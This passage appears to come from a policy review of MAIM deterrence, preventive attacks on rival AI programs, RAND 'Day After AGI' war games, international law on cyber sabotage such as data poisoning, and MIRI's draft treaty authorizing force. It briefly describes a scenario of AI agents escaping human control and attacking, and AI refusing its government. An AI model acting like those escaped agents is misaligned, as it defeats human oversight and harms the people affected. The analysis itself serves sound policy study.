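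Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building ASI as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt, noting that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. However, MAIM would require governments to accept an attack on a country that had not attacked anyone, which most states have rejected since the 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. MAD only required them to accept retaliation after an attack, which the right of self-defense already allowed in principle. A new norm would also have to apply to everyone, so Washington would have to accept that China or Russia could sabotage American laboratories.

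MAIM's stated aims also make the claim of self-defense harder to believe. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt describe MAIM as designed partly "to maintain strategic advantage." Under their wider strategy, the United States would restrict the spread of advanced chips and stay competitive in AI while threatening rivals' projects. China could reasonably suspect that the talk of survival was a pretext for holding it back. The best answer is that MAIM is supposed to be mutual, with American projects equally exposed to sabotage, but China would believe this only if the United States actually left them exposed.

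### Unclear red lines

Deterrence is easier when each side knows what will provoke a response. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI development offers a clear threshold for one. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach ASI through many small advances, none of which seems to justify a war. They call this the "salami slicing" problem.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems doing research without people would be a clear enough line. They cite projections that this process would take months or years to produce ASI, which would give rivals time to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is the latest possible moment to react and leaves little margin if the process is faster than projected. The line is also blurred, because a model built to write better software will usually be better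 at AI research too. Rendall and colleagues suggested in October 2026 that the early stages of such a process may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for developers. If they are right, rivals have some warning but will struggle to agree on when a developer has gone too far.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague lines can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But a government that shuts down another country's power grid knows it has attacked that country, while a laboratory that trains a better coding model may not know it has alarmed anyone. Their fallback is that the rival would learn from early, mild sabotage that it had crossed a line. That could work if the rival noticed the sabotage and knew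 why it had happened, but covert operations are designed to prevent both.

### Poor visibility

A state that wanted to enforce a red line would also need to know how far its rival had progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two possible errors. American intelligence might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or American intelligence might miss a new design that let China advance with little additional hardware. The second error has a partial precedent from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a strong model that had cost much less to build than American ones.

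Arnold adds that spying could make relations worse. An agent who can report on a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival would have trouble telling monitoring from theft. Each side might spread false information to look less advanced. This could lead to the spiral of fear that Shue described, in which each side attacks to avoid being attacked.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but attribute the danger to the ASI race itself, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a prediction, since frightened states might sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends. It is a weaker defense of MAIM as a recommendation, because a government that followed it would prepare to attack, tell its rival so, and then use the same poor information to decide when to act.

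MAIM's remedy is for states to demand inspections under threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that espionage would be enough at first and inspections could come later. This may be realistic while security at AI companies remains poor. But the threat of sabotage gives companies a strong reason to improve it, and they might do so before their governments agreed to inspections.

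### Escalation

Rehman and his RAND colleagues also doubt that the threat would stop a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting one's AI development would be about as bad as suffering a successful attack, since both mean "loss of the program." Halting makes that loss certain, but sabotage might fail, so continuing looks better if losing the program is the only penalty.

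The threat therefore has to include harm worse than sabotage. MIRI explains this with the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the rival in other ways. Sabotage alone probably can't guarantee failure, because developers can restart training from saved copies. Abecassis reports that in two war games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but he had not seen this halt development in any exercise. If denial fails, a state has to threaten targets outside AI, which brings it closer to general war.

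The victim might therefore deter the saboteur. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a government might accept the risk of nuclear war, as President Kennedy's did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. RAND has since studied this choice in more detail as a bargaining problem between rivals.

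Better cybersecurity could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain. That threat is hard to believe. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

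Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop the rival. Protecting a project would cost money that could have gone into research, and repeated mild sabotage would show that the threats were serious. They add that if the rival hardened its sites and refused to negotiate, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions." This inference is unreliable because any state that expected sabotage would protect its data centers, whether or not it hoped to dominate anyone. It is also entitled to protect them on its own territory.

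Some of the RAND critics recommend this kind of protection. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and to make their own programs harder to disable by dispersing, defending and duplicating equipment. Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). A country that followed this advice might look aggressive to one that followed Hendrycks and Khoja's.

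Mazarr's alternative depends on his forecast that ASI will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country gains lasting control at any single moment. If recursive self-improvement gave one side a sudden, large lead, its promise not to use that lead would not reassure anyone.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it, and weapons that would survive to strike back. They find most of these absent or doubtful in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several do not matter, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They argue that a state would sabotage a project because it was dangerous, whether or not anyone had attacked that state. The state also would not need to reveal its identity, because expecting sabotage from someone might be enough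 to deter a developer.

This answers some of the objections, but it also undermines the comparison that gave MAIM its name. According to Mazarr, the Cold War was stable because neither side could hope to gain from striking first. MAIM would make striking first the normal way to keep the peace. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because each side would watch the other so nervously.

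Hendrycks and Khoja themselves offer a better comparison when they liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. The main precedents would then be the attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor and on Iran's nuclear sites, though neither country could destroy an American city in response. Those attacks delayed the programs but left inspectors knowing less about them.

### Sabotage below the level of force

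If a government followed MAIM's steps in order, its first operations would do no physical damage, and different law would apply to them. In *“Attacking” Big Data* (2023), the American law professors Corn and Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully use cyber operations to slow China's AI development, though they say they are not advocating such operations. Their main example is data poisoning, or secretly corrupting the data a model learns from so that it gives wrong results.

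The Lieber Institute's 2024 summary, *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, first rules out self-defense, concluding that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States. It covers general competition in AI, so a supporter of MAIM could say that ASI is different. ASI would be more dangerous, but research on it would still not be an attack. In *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity*, Grimal and Pollard would allow force against a latent threat that is not imminent, a conclusion they call "undeniably controversial." They still require the threat to be of a grave use of force.

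Corn and Jensen then argue that a state may not need to claim self-defense, because most cyber sabotage is not a use of force. How the law applies therefore depends on the type of operation:

| Operation | Is it a use of force? | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No | No general ban, though particular methods may break other rules |
| Secretly corrupting data or software | Probably not, if nothing physical breaks | Non-intervention and sovereignty |
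| Cyberattack that destroys equipment | Probably | Article 2(4) of the UN Charter |
| Kinetic attack | Yes | Article 2(4) of the UN Charter |

States disagree about the second row. France and the Netherlands have said that a cyber operation might count as force even if it causes no physical damage, and the Dutch government mentioned very serious economic effects. Corrupting a training run that cost billions of dollars could test that position.

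A government is legally responsible even for what it does in secret, though secrecy makes that responsibility harder to prove. *Scenario 03*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia, notes that international law attributes the acts of intelligence services to their state.

### The rule against intervention

International law also forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs by means short of force. According to the International Court of Justice, a prohibited intervention must be coercive and must concern the *domaine réservé*, the matters each state may decide freely for itself, such as its political and economic system. Technology policy would normally belong there too, since no treaty limits how capable a state's AI may be. ASI's danger to other countries would not by itself change this, because a matter leaves the reserved domain mainly when states accept international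 obligations about it.

Coercion is the harder element. Corn and Jensen say it depends on the outcome the saboteur intends. Corrupting data may be coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected prerogative, and they want lawyers to judge each case separately. A narrow reading of coercion could exclude all secret sabotage, because a government cannot give in to something it does not know about. Under a wider reading, which Britain adopted in 2022, an act is coercive if it takes away a state's control over something that state is entitled to decide.

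Corn and Jensen's conclusion that some carefully designed sabotage would break no rule is therefore plausible for a small, secret operation that wastes a rival's time, but much less plausible for MAIM. A state practicing MAIM would tell its rival to stop certain research and sabotage the research if the rival refused. Its purpose would be to dictate the rival's AI policy, which is close to the plainest case of coercion. The warnings needed to deter the rival would also be evidence of intervention.

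Corn and Jensen's conclusion also depends on how sovereignty is interpreted. Britain holds that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids cyber operations that fall short of intervention. France holds that a state can violate another's sovereignty by penetrating its computer systems or causing effects on its territory. On the French view, even modest sabotage of a training run would probably be unlawful. The long history of peacetime sabotage, of which they give several examples, does not resolve the disagreement, because states usually deny such operations rather than claim a right to conduct them.

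Two doctrines might excuse sabotage that would otherwise be illegal. The first allows a state to take countermeasures against another that has wronged it, provided they do not involve force. Corn and Jensen doubt that this doctrine applies, because China's research is usually not a wrongful act. The second, the plea of necessity, allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

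The plea of necessity fits the fear of uncontrolled ASI better than self-defense does, because it does not require an armed attack or even a hostile state. In a 1997 case about a dam project, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. But it rejected Hungary's plea, partly because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. A plea based on forecasts about ASI would face the same objections. A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the danger, which would probably disqualify any government whose own companies were racing to build ASI. And the plea does not excuse aggression, so it could not justify bombing a data center.

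### Stuxnet

The best-known operation near the line between sabotage and force is Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010. It destroyed uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while hiding the problem from their operators. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

The Tallinn Manual on cyber operations reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force because it physically damaged equipment. They disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right of self-defense. According to the Lieber Institute article, many others also consider it a use of force, but no state had said so by 2024. Perhaps governments wanted to be able to use such operations themselves, or preferred them to bombing.

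The law distinguishes operations largely by the physical damage they cause, so malware that burned out a data center's chips would probably be a use of force, while malware that quietly spoiled a model's training probably would not. Yet spoiling the training could set a developer back further, so the sabotage that best serves MAIM's purpose of delaying a rival will not always be the sabotage that the law treats most severely.

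Stuxnet was also less effective than many people assume. MIRI estimates that it affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis expects a similar attack on AI hardware to be even less effective, because developers use varied equipment in many places and could switch off the power once they noticed the attack. A developer with a lead of months might absorb such a setback, and its government would then know that someone was willing to attack.

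### When the threat itself is unlawful

The UN Charter forbids both the use and the threat of force, as the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* notes in discussing Iran. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that if a use of force would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use it is illegal too. A government that promised to bomb any data center running fully automated AI research would therefore probably violate the Charter by making the promise. It could avoid this if the target state had consented in advance, and a draft treaty on ASI is meant to secure such consent.

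In the same opinion, the Court could not say whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defense, when its survival was at stake. A supporter of MAIM could point to this, since Hendrycks and Khoja describe a rival's ASI as a threat to a state's survival. But the Court was considering which weapons a state could use once it had a right of self-defense. It did not say that fear for survival could create that right without an armed attack.

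A government could threaten only sabotage that causes no physical damage. This would not be a threat of force, but using it to back a demand could still be unlawful intervention. The government could also hint at consequences without naming them, as governments often do, which is harder to call illegal but easier to ignore. MIRI lists a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat among the conditions for successful deterrence. A government that drew a clear red line and credibly threatened to enforce it with a kinetic attack would leave little doubt that it was threatening force.

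The government might face few consequences for making an illegal threat. NATO's members suffered no penalty for threatening Yugoslavia during the 1999 talks over Kosovo, but Yugoslavia could not threaten them in return. If the United States announced that it would attack Chinese AI projects, China could make the same announcement about American ones, and Washington would have given up its best legal grounds for objecting.

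## RAND's studies of when a state would attack a rival's AI program

MAIM rests partly on a prediction that states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it succeed. Since 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have studied when a government would choose to attack. They have analyzed the incentives and run simulated crises with officials and experts. The analysis of incentives draws on political scientist James Fearon's 1995 theory of war.

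### The commitment problem

War is hard to explain if leaders are rational, because it destroys things that both sides want. Two states that agreed on who would probably win could divide whatever was in dispute accordingly and avoid the losses of fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why they may fail to reach such a deal, as Delaney recounts in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* The first is private information. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and has reason to exaggerate both. The second is the commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot make a promise that binds it later.

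The commitment problem is worst when power is shifting. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it promises its declining rival that it will be generous once it is strong. But the rival knows that nobody will be able to enforce that promise, so it may prefer to fight now, even if the rising state means what it says.

In an invented example, two states are dividing something worth 50 in each of two periods. A war in the first period would settle both periods, giving the winner all 100 and costing each side 10. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning if it fights now, but only a 0.1 chance if it waits until the second period. In peacetime, the rising state gives away no more than it must to avoid a war.

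If the declining state fights now, it can expect:

*0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60*

If the declining state waits, it can get at most the whole 50 in the first period. In the second period, a war would bring it 0.1 × 50 − 10, or −5. It would be worse off fighting than accepting nothing, so the rising state can offer it nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most 50, and the declining state attacks.

The rising state expects only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from the war, so both states would do better under a peace that gave 65 to the declining state and 35 to the rising one. But the rising state would have to hand over 15 in the second period, when it could keep all 50 without any penalty. The example depends on how the two states bargain, because a declining state that could still negotiate good terms after losing its strength would have less reason to attack.

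This explains why a state might attack but does not justify the attack. The rising state in the example has wronged nobody and is not planning a war. The two states would not fight in the second period, because the declining state would be too weak to resist. *Preventive War*, an online lesson from Game Theory 101, says more generally that once power has shifted, the two states will settle peacefully, on terms that may be very bad for the one that declined. Article 51 gives a state no right to attack to avoid a bad settlement.

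Delaney thinks the commitment problem would be unusually severe with ASI. Delaney estimates that a country that built ASI alone would have a better than even chance of gaining an advantage so decisive that no one could punish it for breaking earlier agreements. Its rivals might accept its ASI if it could guarantee to share the benefits, since that would be far better than risking nuclear war, but it has no obvious way to guarantee this. One reader replied that the chance of such an advantage was below 10 percent, because even ASI would struggle to disable another country's nuclear forces reliably. Both figures are personal judgments, but a government that believed Delaney's estimate would have a much stronger motive to attack than one that believed the reader's.

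Delaney suggests two technologies that might make promises more believable: reliable lie detection for leaders, and AI that refuses to help its own government dominate others. The second would work only if rivals could check that the model they inspected was the one the government would later use. More openness could reduce miscalculation, though Delaney concedes that a state might become more frightened once it learned how far its rival had progressed.

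### Four variables

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to AGI. They consider the political consequences if rapid progress toward AGI continues, without judging whether it will. Their four variables are the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Clark (2025) quotes these variables in *Import AI 430*. Conflict here can mean either war or excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger.

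Each variable corresponds to a number in the example above, and changing any one of them is enough to restore peace.

| Variable | Change to the example | Fighting now | Waiting (at most) | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Shift in power | Chance of winning later is 0.5, not 0.1 | 60 | 50 + (0.5 × 50 − 10) = 65 | No |
| Effectiveness of attacking | Chance of winning now is 0.5, not 0.7 | 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 | 50 | No |
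| Cost of attacking | War costs each side 30, not 10 | 0.7 × 100 − 30 = 40 | 50 | No |
| Inevitability of conflict | Even chance that the rising state later shares equally | 60 | 50 + (0.5 × 25) = 62.5 | No |

The numbers are arbitrary, so the table doesn't show how likely a real war is. But it helps explain why a state could fear a rival's progress and still not attack. To attack, the state has to expect a large loss of power, a good chance of preventing that loss, consequences it can bear and a hostile rival, all at the same time.

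Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which a rival's AI program might lead to war and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Clark infers that the danger would be smaller if AI spread slowly through economies and armies, because countries that were behind would feel they had time to catch up.

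A government can also influence the second and third variables by making its AI program harder to destroy. Burdette and Demelash, like Frelinger and Mueller, recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centers, so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. These measures could reduce the temptation to attack without anyone having to trust a rival's promises, though they make development slower or more expensive.

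### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash's other conclusion, which matters more for judging legitimacy, is that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison for preventive attacks, which include strikes too limited to be called wars.

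If Burdette and Demelash are right, a state that attacks a rival's AI program is more likely to be the leader, striking a country that is trying to catch up. This is plausible, because a state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and wouldn't have to act on a forecast. The leader might also have better weapons and cyber tools, which would make an attack more likely to work. Most arguments for attacking an AI program instead assume that the attacker is behind. In MAIM, for example, a state that is falling behind sabotages the leader because it fears for its survival.

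A state that already had AGI would find it very hard to justify attacking a rival's program as self-defense. The attacker would be the stronger party, and its target would only be developing something the attacker already had. If building AGI made a country a legitimate target, the attacker would have been one too when it was building its own, as in Rodin's conspiracy paradox. The attacker would also struggle to show that force was necessary, since it could use its AGI to strengthen its defenses instead. Other governments would also have an obvious reason to suspect a pretext. Iraq emphasized Israel's own secret nuclear program after the Osirak raid, and a country with the world's only AGI would face similar complaints from almost everyone.

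The leading state could reply that its rival was more dangerous than itself, because the rival's government was violent or its developers were careless. It might sincerely believe that a second AGI project would lose control of its system. This argument would be stronger if the leading state had first offered to share its safety methods or to put both programs under inspection. Without such an offer, it would be asking other states to accept its permanent supremacy based only on its own judgment that it was less dangerous.

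A state that attacked to prevent a monopoly would probably get more sympathy, because it could say it was trying to avoid domination rather than to dominate others. Its legal position would be little better, since the rival would still not have attacked it.

### Fearon on AGI and nuclear weapons

In a chapter published thirty years after his article on war, Fearon considers whether AGI would shift power as much as many people expect. He argues that AGI would not give a country decisive power over a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. The chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, an international affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania.

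Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the population, but a nuclear-armed state can destroy cities without winning a battle. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the US population, but which the United States cannot safely invade. He compares war between major powers before the nuclear age to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the issue may outbid a stronger opponent. On this view, a state whose economy AGI had made ten times larger still could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give way on something vital.

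AGI could change this only if it made possible a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defense against them. Fearon doubts both. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose some of its moves at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict without information the attacker would not have.

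A defense would face similar problems. Missiles that change course are hard to intercept, and a state could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Fearon suggests that if smugglers can bring huge quantities of drugs into a country, a government might be able to smuggle in small nuclear devices. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

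He allows for exceptions. An AI that could control almost everyone's minds would defeat these precautions, but he considers that fanciful. He finds it more realistic that AGI might make existing nuclear forces less secure for a time, and states would then race to protect them. In a severe crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike first. AGI could also help a country seize territory that its opponent did not consider vital, or disable American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan.

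In the earlier example, nuclear weapons would keep the declining state's later position from collapsing and make a war far more destructive. Either effect could remove the reason to attack. This weakens the claim that a rival's AGI would threaten the survival of the United States or China, which is the claim a government would most need to excuse a preventive attack.

The argument applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, and only to what a government could do with AGI. Fearon writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. A state worried that a rival would lose control of its ASI could therefore fully agree with him about nuclear deterrence and still want to attack.

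### Mueller on what leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than the truth about it. A government that thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it has a motive to attack, even if it is wrong. Mueller recalls that Japan's leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because their strategic situation seemed desperate. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AGI race decisively would feel similarly. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in another chapter that a state in this position may feel an "imperative to strike first."

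Mueller does not expect such a war, however. He argues that deterrence usually works despite the many reasons states and leaders have always had to hate each other, particularly between great powers, for whom the damage a war would do is obvious. He also notes that China might not want to stop American progress. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and use AGI more effectively. That would give China good reason to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them.

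He is more worried about small or secret attacks, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations. An attacker that expects to stay hidden fears retaliation less, and some of these methods are so cheap that they might seem worth trying even if they are unlikely to succeed. But a small attack can grow into a large war if the victim finds out who did it. Low estimates of the chance of war may therefore not apply to smaller attacks, including those that states would try first under MAIM.

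Fearon and Mueller could both be right, since leaders might believe that AGI was about to end nuclear deterrence when it was not. An attack would then be understandable but mistaken, and sincere fear alone would not meet Dipert's standard of evidence. Other governments with good advisers would know the arguments against such fears and might reasonably ask why the attacker had ignored them.

If leaders' beliefs are the problem, persuading them of Fearon's view would make an attack less likely. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also argues that AGI will not bring decisive battlefield victories, and concludes that the more policymakers agree, the less likely preventive conflict should be. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He admits that governments have less influence over such beliefs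 than companies, which attract investment by promising a revolution. Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, warns that although policymakers need to understand how powerful AI may become, those who take the idea most seriously may also be the most willing to use force.

The collection's contributors disagree about whether slowing AI development would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster, more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal would reduce the problem of private information, but it might worsen the commitment problem, since a fast, visible shift in power would alarm a declining state. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more optimistic. They expect the major powers to reach AI milestones at about the same time,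 and think a country with a temporary lead would be too unsure how long its lead would last to take dramatic risks.

### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has also run exercises, called "Day After AGI," in which players must respond to a rival's progress. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. They discuss what a crisis means for the country, consider options their staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action.

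Each session lasts two hours. Rich Girven, who works on the project at RAND, reported that his team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. They played for a total of more than 1,400 hours, which works out to about 13 players per session. RAND has since run hundreds of these simulations, according to its page on the *"Day After" AGI Games*.

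The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to a preventive attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of it. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second stage, a leading American AI company said it had passed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for direct support.

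The players mostly looked for ways to help American developers. They often favored investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, and suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims for itself, because the right response depended on whether China's timetable and the company's announcement were credible. The recommendations that Predd and colleagues highlight do not include an attack on the Chinese program.

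Players' views of AGI affected how much risk they would accept. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views of this advantage also influenced how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasized safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

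This fits Mueller's argument, because players who faced the same facts recommended different policies depending on what they believed about AGI. It also weakly supports Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely. The support is weak because the scenario included an American company that was doing well, which gave players an easy alternative to attacking China. The results might have been different if China had been about to win and no American company had been close.

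*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players had to respond to a cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control, rather than by a rival state. One of the players' main needs was to find out who was responsible. A government that guessed wrong might retaliate against an innocent country, and could sincerely call it self-defense.

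These exercises are better for learning which questions officials would ask than for predicting what a president would do. The players risked nothing, knew the crisis was fictional and had two hours to resolve it. They also represented only the American government, so the sessions could not show how Chinese leaders would react to each move. In the war games Abecassis describes, players represented both countries and often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This suggests that a game's design can strongly affect how aggressive its players are, though it does not prove that real governments would do the same.

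### Would people authorize a strike?

Survey evidence is much more limited. In one informal online experiment, a researcher recruited 42 people from a chat group connected to a forum that often discusses AI risk. About half, selected at random, read a scenario in which they were president of the United States. In the scenario, China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and China planned to give it control of the country's systems, including its military, within days or weeks. The president's national security team unanimously recommended an immediate strike using every available capability. Of those who read this scenario, 38 percent authorized the strike.

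That is only about eight people. With so few answers, the true share among similar people could easily be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. The participants also knew more about AI than most people do, and may have been more inclined to believe that a self-improving system would be dangerous. Most of them refused to attack even though the wording pushed them toward it. They read that all their advisers agreed and that more reliable intelligence would not arrive in time, and the text did not mention that China could respond with nuclear weapons.

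The researcher mainly wanted to know whether thinking about such a crisis would change people's expectations of cooperation. Those who had read the scenario gave the United States and China a 19 percent chance of jointly pausing AI development within the next hundred years, compared with 13 percent among those who had not. They also gave higher estimates for three other kinds of cooperation. The differences were small and may not appear in a larger group, but they do not suggest that imagining a war made people more fatalistic about avoiding one.

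There appears to be no large, representative survey of public opinion on striking a rival's AI program. A useful one would vary the facts that matter most for legitimacy, such as whether the rival had threatened anyone, whether the attacker had AGI itself, and how many people the strike would kill. It would also need to include people outside the United States. From a survey of Americans, a president might learn what voters would tolerate, but would learn little about whether China, or a country that hosted the data centers, would ever accept the attack as legitimate.

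## A draft treaty that would authorize force against superintelligence projects

States could try to agree in advance on when force against an AI program would be legitimate. They could sign a treaty in which they all give up building superintelligence and allow members to use force against anyone who tries to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a ban of this kind in 2023, and MIRI published two drafts of a treaty in 2025.

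### Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky responded in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which argued that six months was far too short and proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He argued that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

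The article came up at a White House press briefing. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that the United States and China were the countries most likely to strike each other's data centers, and that any such strike would start a war. Forum readers noticed that the proposal applied to countries that had never accepted the ban. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed out that governments had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a treaty "to bomb anyone we think has a reactor."

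Yudkowsky defended the proposal in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the police will not come for them, and a government that built no superintelligence would know that its data centers were safe from bombing. He adds that attacks by individuals would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on the work.

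Yudkowsky's hardest case is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips, built an unmonitored data center and ignored all warnings, he would have other countries destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would take the risk. He also wants the threat stated plainly, because he thinks many wars have begun when a government misread a vague warning. A plain threat would avoid MAIM's problem of unclear red lines. It would not make the rule fair, and Yudkowsky concedes that predictable force can be unjust.

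### Two versions of the treaty

The first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its writers admit at the start that they are "not well-versed in international law." In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

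Both versions would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that many to train. Both would also move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored sites. Neither would allow countries outside the treaty to have such clusters.

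The article on force is almost the same in the two versions. The main differences concern who would be in charge:

| Question | Book version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the governing council? | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | At first, only the United States and China |
| How does it decide? | Usually by majority vote | By consensus, so either country can block a decision |
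| Do all members have a say? | Yes, in an assembly that elects council members and receives reports on uses of force | Only through consultation and a review conference every three years |
| Who approves medium-sized training runs? | An international agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing |
| Who can block an amendment? | Any member state | Any council member |

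The November version is more realistic, because the United States and China would be unlikely to join a treaty under which smaller states could outvote them. But that version gives other countries much less protection if either country misuses force.

### When a member could attack

*Article XII*, on "Protective Actions," begins by claiming self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter and declares that artificial superintelligence anywhere would threaten every member. It says that because the threat could develop so quickly, self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions." A strike on an unfinished project would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, since it would not be answering an imminent attack.

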